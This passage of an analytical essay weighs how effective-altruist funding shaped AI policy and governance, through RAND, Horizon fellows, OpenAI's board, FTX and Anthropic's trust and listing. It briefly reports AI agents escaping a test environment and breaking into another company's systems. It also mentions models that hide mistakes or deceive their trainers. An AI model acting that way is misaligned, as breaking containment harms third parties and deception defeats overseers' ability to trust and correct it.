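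A fellow works for a senator, who can ignore the fellow's advice, and the senators in Politico's report had already chosen to work on AI. A list of placements doesn't show whether a fellow changed a senator's mind or drafted what the senator wanted anyway. It would be more informative to compare the AI bills from offices that took a fellow with those from similar offices that applied for one and didn't get one.

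The fellowships may have a larger effect after they end. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that 100 per cent of fellows stayed in policy or public service afterwards, while Longterm Wiki puts the share at over 90 per cent. Founders Pledge wants donors to support the programme, so it has a reason to choose flattering numbers, but even the lower figure is high. A senator looking for an AI adviser in 2030 will probably find several former fellows among the applicants.

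Funding can also pass through intermediaries. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* described two AI policy groups that appeared in 2023. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was funded by Rethink Priorities, a think tank with ties to effective altruism that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. A search for direct grants would have missed this connection. The other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was funded entirely by its founder, so not every organisation worried about AI had the same source of money.

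### RAND and the executive order

RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s, is a better test of influence because there is a document to examine. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk. Of that, $10.5 million was for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose. He divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for policy research.

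Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million in 2024, then $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a further $10 million in September 2025, over three years, for a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. With the earlier funding, the total is $34.5 million. Open Philanthropy had less control over each project because it let Matheny decide how to spend most of the money. But it had chosen him because it admired his earlier work, so it may not have needed to give him instructions.

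In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to draft it. Politico's sources described "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that made developers of powerful models report their safety tests to the government. A RAND spokesperson described only initial recommendations for some provisions. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, demanding details. Cruz added that the order contained all six policy recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress the month before Biden signed it.

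This is much better evidence of influence than a grant, because anyone can compare the testimony with the order. It still isn't conclusive, because if five other advisers had recommended the same six things, the order might have looked the same without RAND. The strongest evidence would be an unusual provision that RAND proposed, that nobody else had thought of, and that the White House adopted.

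Such connections are easy to get wrong, and two mistakes in Cruz's letter make the network look tighter than it was. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, although most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but VentureBeat reported that Matheny had left it at the end of 2023.

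### Lobbying and election money

AI companies also reach officials through lobbying. Lazzaro reports that federal lobbying cost five technology companies (Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta) nearly $69 million in 2022, about 23 times the $3 million a year that a Horizon class receives in stipends. The comparison is rough because the companies also lobby about tax and competition, among other things, and a fellow inside a senator's office may learn more than a lobbyist outside it. Even so, critics who treat the Horizon programme as a threat to democracy can hardly ignore the companies' lobbying.

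In the 2026 elections, industry money is funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action supports candidates who want AI safeguards, and Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026. According to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), Anthropic is the main funder of Public First Action, which provides most of the money for another committee, the Jobs and Democracy PAC.

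Anthropic, itself an AI company, made the best-known donation in support of regulating AI companies. It may sincerely want the rules, or it may expect them to burden its rivals more, and a disclosure form doesn't show which.

The industry's groups spent more than the pro-safety groups, but Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It also judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer receives grants from Coefficient, so it isn't a neutral judge of which side did well. Its second finding is perhaps more believable because it is less flattering to its funder. If AI decided few votes, neither side gained very much from the millions it spent.

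### Money from Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic may soon matter more as a source of charitable donations than of political ones. The Associated Press reported that the company went public on 19 November 2026 and closed its first day of trading valued at roughly $1.75 trillion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company would match those gifts.

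At that valuation, a thousandth of the company is worth $1.75 billion. If shareholders gave that much to AI safety in one year, they would probably outspend Coefficient. Before the listing, Torres (2026) predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that it would bring "billions and billions of dollars" to the movement, and called this a reason to worry. Coefficient is preparing for a "potential wave" of new philanthropic money, but says it doesn't know how much will arrive or when. It doesn't name Anthropic.

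The amount that eventually reaches AI safety could be a few hundred million dollars a year or many times that. Donors may not fulfil their pledges, or may prefer to give to malaria nets or farm animals. The value of the shares is also uncertain, since they fell below their offer price within a week before recovering strongly.

The source of the money may matter more than the amount. If Anthropic's shareholders become the main supporters of independent AI research, many of the people who test Anthropic's models and debate how governments should regulate the company will depend on gifts of its shares. They could remain honest and still find it hard to convince others that they are. A researcher who recommended that governments halt work on models like Anthropic's would be supporting a policy that could shrink their next grant.

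### Tracing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The copy posted by akrolsmir (2026) listed 1,134 signatures that day, 867 of them with names.

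Wang, writing in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, says the letter's signatories called on the government to slow development down, and he describes the letter as part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, reads it more narrowly. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he praises it for separating the groundwork for a future intervention from a demand to intervene now. Some signatories may therefore want that groundwork without favouring the slowdown that Wang attributes to them.

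Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Wang traces Encode through its donors, and Guidelight through its leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler. His main links look like this when sorted by kind:

| Link | Kind | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode | Funding | A donor who worries about AI risk helps to pay for one of the organisers |
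| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient | Funding of another organisation | Hedley has a working tie to a Coefficient grantee |
| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25 | Past employment | He worked in the movement's philanthropy and probably shares some of its concerns |
| Longview received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund | Funding of a past employer | Nothing about the letter, since FTX collapsed in 2022, before he held that post |
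| Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist | Past employment | Very little about Adler's own views |
| Adler gave money to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Anthropic's money largely supports | Shared politics | He and Anthropic agree on something, and the money went out of his pocket |
| Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at a movement conference in 2016 | Acquaintance | He has known the movement for a decade |

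Together these are good evidence that Hedley is close to effective altruism, but weak evidence that Adler is. The direct funding links are to Encode. Wang points to two of its donors, one of them the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but a donation to Encode doesn't show that the donor paid for the letter or knew about it. The organisers' role wasn't secret either, since Wang quotes a public acknowledgement of their "organizational support".

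How much such links prove depends on how common they are. Suppose you start with a 20 per cent estimate of the chance that the movement's leaders planned the letter. If they did, Wang would be certain to find ties like these. If they didn't, he might still find them 90 per cent of the time, because one foundation supplies most of the field's philanthropic money and nearly everyone in AI safety has some tie to it. Finding the ties would then raise your estimate from 20 per cent to just under 22. If only 10 per cent of unconnected organisers had such ties, finding them would raise it to 71 per cent. To estimate how common the ties are, Wang would have to trace the organisers of an unrelated AI letter in the same way.

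Wang also points out that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills two days after the disclosure, and that Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign and the largest to Obernolte's. The contributions are relevant, but companies often give to politicians who already agree with them. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an earlier one, so at least part of it was not a response to the incident.

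Drafts of the letter from before 21 July would be real evidence of premeditation, and so would a grant for the letter or messages between funders and organisers. Such evidence would still not explain why 867 people signed. Nobody has shown that they did so because of Hedley's old job, and many of them risked annoying their employers.

Personal acquaintance can matter a great deal. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and that Thiel became the company's first investor. That introduction may have done more for AI than most of the grants in this field. But historians can trace it to a specific investment, and they can't trace any of Wang's acquaintances to a result that definite.

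The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) makes a better point in a second tracing exercise, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Coxon, a programmer, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence that spread very widely. Many people took him for an insider alarmed by his work. Goertzel argues that Coxon had belonged to a network of people with these fears before he joined any AI company, and that the network helped to publicise his exit. If so, his resignation is weaker evidence about what he saw at Anthropic, because he might have reached the same conclusion anywhere. His ties to the network aren't evidence of bad faith. Goertzel himself thinks the fear "seems heartfelt", and Coxon left two months before his shares were due to vest.

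### The campaign against the movement

The administration had been using the same sort of material for weeks before Wang published. In mid-September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. According to Forlini, Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collects other attacks. Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also reports that officials were portraying effective altruists as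 the enemy.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that organizations with ties to the movement form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation and would handicap America against its competitors. The grant records support part of this. Many of these organizations share a funder, and many want stricter rules. But the records don't support the suggestion that the concern is therefore manufactured, since people also fund organizations to address real problems.

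The memo that circulated in the White House that month goes further. According to Curi and Caputo, its author says the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' interest in whether shrimp can suffer. The author lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly tying any of them to Dario Amodei, the memo's main target, and mentions the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried without linking him to those issues. Because the author doesn't always claim a connection, the argument is weaker than guilt by association.

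The campaign doesn't seem to have worked on the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and thinks hostility to AI has grown since the attacks began. The attacks may not have caused the increase, because the public was also hearing about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. But it is hard to dismiss the belief as a small network's obsession when most Americans share it, even if the network helped to spread it.

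Critics on the left interpret the same funding differently. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an article for The New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves. Critics in Politico's 2023 report also feared that talk of distant dangers would distract Congress from rules that restrained tech companies right away. Sacks, by contrast, complains that the movement wants to restrain those companies too much.

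We can't tell from the grant records which of them is right. To find out, we would have to look at which companies would lose money under the rules the grantees proposed. Both may be partly right, since a movement can help rich people feel good about their fortunes and also press for laws that those people's companies dislike.

The natural reply to all these critics is that identifying a network doesn't answer its arguments. Forlini describes the administration's attacks as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation. If a safety researcher publishes a test in which a model hides its mistakes, anyone can rerun the test, and the result will be the same whoever paid for it. The reply is less effective when a researcher asks for trust, for instance by estimating from experience that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Then it's reasonable to ask who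 pays the researcher, and equally reasonable to ask what an official or a chip company stands to gain from calling the danger a hoax.

### From presence to control

The records discussed so far mostly establish that organisations had people in particular offices. That alone does not show that they influenced decisions there, let alone controlled them. Politico quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the arrival of the movement's people in Washington "an epic infiltration". Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thinks those officials were duped is wrong. Beall had his own record to defend, but critics still have to rule out the possibility he describes, that the government would have acted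 in much the same way without effective altruists.

People who work at an organisation don't always agree with its funders. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, publicly called the quarrel between effective altruists and their opponents a distraction from AI policy, and told VentureBeat that neither philosophy was "particularly helpful". His comments show that the funding didn't dictate what everyone at RAND could say, though one dissenter isn't enough to show that its managers were free of influence.

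Control requires more than influence, because whoever controls a decision can stop others from reversing it. Biden's executive order does not show control in this sense. RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn it, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. If RAND shaped the order as much as Cruz believed, then some $16 million and a great deal of expertise went into a policy that lasted less than fifteen months.

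Coefficient's power over its own field is much closer to control. Epoch AI, a research group that many journalists and officials rely on for data about AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with the help of a three-year, $68 million grant from Coefficient. If Coefficient did not renew the grant in 2029, Epoch would probably have to find another donor of that size quickly or lay off much of its staff, and no voter or minister could overrule the decision.

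## Case histories: OpenAI, FTX and Anthropic

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI, then a fifteen-month-old nonprofit laboratory, by granting it $30 million over three years. Karnofsky also took a seat on OpenAI's board.

### OpenAI: the grant and the board seat

Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work its money funded. If OpenAI had even a modest chance of building transformative AI, one director who took the dangers seriously might do more good than dozens of research grants. The grant looked small beside the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, but OpenAI later said it had actually received about $130 million in donations, nearly a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy.

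Few people could have stopped the grant. Moskovitz and Tuna could have withheld the money, and OpenAI could have turned it down. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was honest and let readers discount the judgement behind the grant as they saw fit, but it didn't give the decision to anyone less involved.

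In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company that capped investors' returns, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky, then a director, left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis launched Anthropic, a competitor. People still disagree about what he achieved, and there is little evidence for either side because the board met in private. A critic can say that Open Philanthropy gave money and respectability to a laboratory that went on to start a commercial race. A defender can reply that OpenAI would have found the money anyway, as Microsoft's investment suggests, and that having one director worried about AI's risks was better than having none.

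### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had served on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

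Some investors immediately blamed effective altruism, and the vote count partly supports them. The majority for dismissal depended on Toner and McCauley, but also on Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom had come from the movement.

The evidence about motives is mixed. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, and Altman had tried to remove her from the board because of it. In testimony that became public in 2025, Sutskever said that after the dismissal the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic. He also recalled Toner saying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Toner disputes his account of the merger talks.

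Sutskever's own complaint, though, was about honesty. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. Toner later said that Altman hadn't told the board about ChatGPT before its release and had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the decision. OpenAI commissioned that review and published only a summary, so the finding isn't conclusive.

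Distrust explains the vote better than ideology does, because it accounts for all four directors. The movement's ideas may explain why two of them were willing to risk the whole company over that distrust. The two explanations partly overlap, since a director who fears catastrophe has more reason than most to mind when a chief executive misinforms the board about safety.

The journalist Garrison Lovely has examined another charge against the movement, that it shows a "strange detachment from practical expertise". The charge is partly justified by how the directors handled the aftermath of Altman's firing. They gave the staff no examples of what he had done. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned within days, and most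 of the directors who had removed him left the board.

OpenAI's founders had set up the nonprofit board so that people with no stake in the profits could stop the company. The directors were legally entitled to dismiss Altman and may have been right to do it, but they gave the people affected no reason to accept the decision. The episode counts against the view that the movement secretly controls AI, since two people close to it shared legal control of the leading company and lost it in under a week. It counts at least as much against the hope that a few conscientious directors could restrain such a company on the public's behalf.

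### What OpenAI's restructuring changed

Elected officials had a say when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Such a company has to weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 per cent of the shares. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

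On paper, these are stronger powers over individual releases than the 2023 board had. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Christiano joined the foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The chief executive or someone he designates still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

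The memorandum may not be permanent. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it interferes with a stock market listing. OpenAI would still have to ask them, and they are elected officials.

### FTX and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune came closer than anything else to giving the movement a second funder on the scale of Open Philanthropy. According to Torres, MacAskill had lunch with him in 2012 and persuaded him to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the income. Bankman-Fried went into finance and then founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2022 his FTX Future Fund announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, mostly to longtermist causes. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the fund.

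By September the fund had committed about $160 million. Bankman-Fried's foundation gave money to AI safety groups, including $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.25 million to Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI. The largest sum for AI was FTX's investment of about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, which was most of what Anthropic raised in that round.

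A handful of people made the fund's grants, and Bankman-Fried could end the whole programme by himself. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried had been using customers' deposits to cover his trading firm's losses and spending, and about $8 billion was missing. He is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

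The movement's way of reasoning may have contributed to what happened at FTX. In a 2022 interview, Bankman-Fried said he would accept a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and that he would keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is up by 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm, testified that he considered himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted within that outlook.

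This is real evidence that a crude form of expected-value reasoning shaped how Bankman-Fried thought about risk, but weaker evidence that it led to the fraud. He told another journalist after the collapse that much of his talk about ethics had been for show. The head of Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that failed the same year, also went to prison for fraud, and effective altruism played no part in that case. MacAskill and other leading figures had said in print that noble ends don't justify this sort of conduct, though someone still has to enforce such a rule.

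The FTX post-mortems revealed worse problems with effective altruism's oversight than with its philosophy. Time reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried from 2018 onwards, calling him dishonest and careless about ordinary business controls. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. Both can be true, because leaders could have had good reason to distrust him without knowing that he was stealing. Professional investors with far more of their own money at risk also missed the fraud, but effective altruists, unlike those investors, had held him up as a moral example.

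After FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote in *William MacAskill's Shortform* that he had grown warier of the movement's "high-trust culture" and wanted robust governance instead of reliance on judgements of its leaders' character. That is a sensible lesson from a collapse in which over a million people lost money. Effective Ventures eventually paid the bankrupt estate about $27 million, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also sold its shares in Anthropic, one of the movement's favourite investments, for about $1.3 billion, which helped to repay FTX's victims.

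### Anthropic's reason for existing

Dario and Daniela Amodei and five others who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that the worst safety problems might appear only in the most capable models, and that some safety techniques work only on large ones. Safety researchers would therefore need access to such models, and the surest way to get it was to work at a company that built them and put safety first. The founders also argued that commercial success would pay for the research, and that a competitor with high standards might shame or tempt other companies into raising theirs, in a "race to the top".

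Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. At first it responded to this risk by holding back its chatbot, Claude, whose first version it trained in the spring of 2022 but didn't release until 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. The delay still may not have kept Anthropic out of the race. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because they had heard rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic.

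Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after his dealings with Dario Amodei that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier, and its later models have routinely done the same. Some employees have replied that restraint was a strategic priority for a while and never a promise. Without a written commitment, outsiders can't tell a broken promise from a misunderstanding. If a major investor could be mistaken about something so basic, the public had little chance of holding Anthropic to it.

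Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues that the race would continue without it. Too many of its competitors don't believe in the risks, he says, and they would be delighted to see Anthropic drop out. Even if he is right about today, he could be wrong about 2021, when there were fewer competitors and a new one made more difference. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, observes that the leading companies are racing out of fear of one another, with each chief executive believing himself "the safe pair of hands". If every company can use the same argument for carrying on, we can't use it to decide which of them, if any, should.

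### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to create a check on its founders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors ordinarily answer only to shareholders, while the public has no contract with an AI company and no way to make it pay for harm. The company therefore created a trust of five people with no financial interest in it, and gave them a special class of shares and the power to elect and remove a growing number of directors. It expected the trustees to stay out of daily business and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had reason to test new models carefully.

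Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They included Christiano, RAND's Jason Matheny, and Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures' American arm. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals.

By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, all the trustees had changed except the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell. The others were Ben Bernanke, once head of the Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one place was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. People who worry about the movement's influence should welcome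 the change, though it may disappoint those who wanted trustees able to recognise a dangerous model.

The listing also gave the founders a single special share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, as set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors. But the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of those seats and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report.

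| Board seats | Who chooses | Who can block the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The founders, if most of them agree | Nobody |
| 3 | The trust | Nobody, under the ordinary rules |
| 1 | The trust | The nominating committee, followed by a vote of employees |

If the trust and the founders came into conflict, control of the board could therefore depend on Anthropic's staff, which is why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Most employees presumably own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023, employees with shares to sell brought back the chief executive.

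The trust's directors have sometimes been less than a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three trust directors and three others, and that the chief executive could break a tie. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, says that a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trust, with the required majority rising over time. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questions whether this leaves the trust with any real power. Outsiders couldn't check as of early October 2026, because the trust agreement wasn't public.

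The new share structure does protect Anthropic from impatient investors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that people who bought shares in the listing can't outvote the founders on anything. The founders' share lapses only after the number of the seven still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days. This protection is equally useful to founders whether they want to go slowly or hurry. It also isn't clear who would make the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

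### The delayed training run

Anthropic has since used its freedom to go slowly. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In June, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic had called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But Mowshowitz had read the October filing as a sign that the company wouldn't slow down on its own.

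The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost for the sake of caution, but its safety benefit is less clear. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors kept working too. Because of the unilateralist's curse, one company's restraint achieves little if any other company can go ahead.

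It was also a private judgement. No law required Amodei to wait, and none prevents him from changing his mind. People who think six weeks is absurdly short have no one to appeal to, and neither do patients who fear the delay will hold up a cure. The public would have had the same say if the same few people had decided to start six weeks early.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the most careful defence of working at such a company. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about how AI systems might seek power and deceive the people training them. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave.

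Carlsmith raises a good objection to his own job. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He replies that even an obedient system could do terrible harm if somebody worded its instructions badly, and that there may be a wide grey area between obeying and disobeying. He also wants to see how his abstract ideas about safety work at a company that might use them.

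He feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about one with it. A leading company can model good practice, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation, and he thinks this probably outweighs what Anthropic adds to the race, though he is less sure than he'd like. He also doesn't think that whether Anthropic should exist settles whether he should work there, since a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. A safety inspector at a chemical plant can do so, but the argument is less reassuring when hundreds of people reason the same way and the plant depends on them to run.

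He concedes several of the critics' points. Anthropic already employs many of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise the company. He says he is "biting the bullet" on adding to their number. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish writing about his work there, though not about AI in general. He expects some pressure from his salary and shares, and plans to live so that he could afford to leave.

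Readers argued in particular about Carlsmith's shares in Anthropic. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* wanted him to refuse them, because it might one day matter that people could see he had no conflict of interest. Another point raised in the thread was that a warning carries more weight when the person giving it stands to lose money by it. But if Carlsmith ever says that a model is safe, the shares will make him harder to believe.

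### Too close to restrain the industry?

Carlsmith's choice is a small example of what Williams thinks has gone wrong with effective altruism. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Williams argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies to stop them and too open to handing the future to AI. He wants humanists, people who put human beings first, to lead instead.

His point about closeness doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A founder who gives away 80 per cent, as all seven have pledged to do, keeps about $4 billion. If new regulation cut the share price by 10 per cent, that founder would lose $400 million personally and have $1.6 billion less to give to charity. The loss to charity would give even a founder who cared nothing for money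 an altruistic reason to dislike the regulation.

Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, says the listing turned many employees who are effective altruists, openly or otherwise, into billionaires and multimillionaires. He may be right, but the label is so vague that his claim is hard to check. Williams's argument would hold however many employees are effective altruists, as long as the people best placed to speak for the movement on AI had friends, spouses, colleagues or future donors at the companies. The first OpenAI grant shows how early those ties began.

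Conduct is a better test than ties, and the record is mixed. When California considered a safety bill in 2024, SB 1047, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Many employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow the technology down. Herbst reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A captured employee trying to please investors would be unlikely to say that. But Hubinger still works there, as do most of the people who share his view.

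Williams therefore has a strong case if he means that the movement shouldn't be the main check on AI companies. A regulator with these ties would have to recuse itself from decisions about Anthropic. But people inside the companies could still help to restrain them, because they know things that outsiders don't. A government that wanted to halt a training run would need some of them to explain what to look for.

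### How much a few cases can prove

The cases of OpenAI, FTX and Anthropic are connected, though critics often cite them as if they were three separate trials of the same model. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy funded it, Bankman-Fried financed Amodei's next company, Anthropic, and OpenAI's directors discussed merging with Anthropic after they dismissed Altman. Christiano has had a role at both AI companies and took a grant from FTX's foundation. Much of what the cases have in common could come from the shared habits of a single circle of people.

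The three cases are also not a random sample. They're famous because they involved enormous sums or went badly wrong, and few people write case histories of careful grants that worked. Even if the sample were random and independent, and all three counted as failures, which is harsh on Anthropic, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true failure rate as low as 37 per cent, because 0.37³ is about 0.05.

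It is easier to disprove a general claim with a few cases than to prove one. OpenAI shows that a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive can still be unable to control him, and FTX is evidence against the idea that shared values can replace an audit. It is much harder to show that effective altruism caused either failure, because company boards often fail to control founders and many cryptocurrency firms failed in 2022.

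The most useful comparison would be with AI companies that have few ties to the movement, such as Meta and xAI. If they had been just as quick to release models and just as slow to accept outside checks, the fault would lie mainly with private control of the technology. If they had been much worse, Carlsmith's preference for a world with Anthropic in it would look better justified, though OpenAI's employees and investors would still have shown that a board's good intentions can have little effect once a company is worth tens of billions of dollars.

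## The record of predictions about AI

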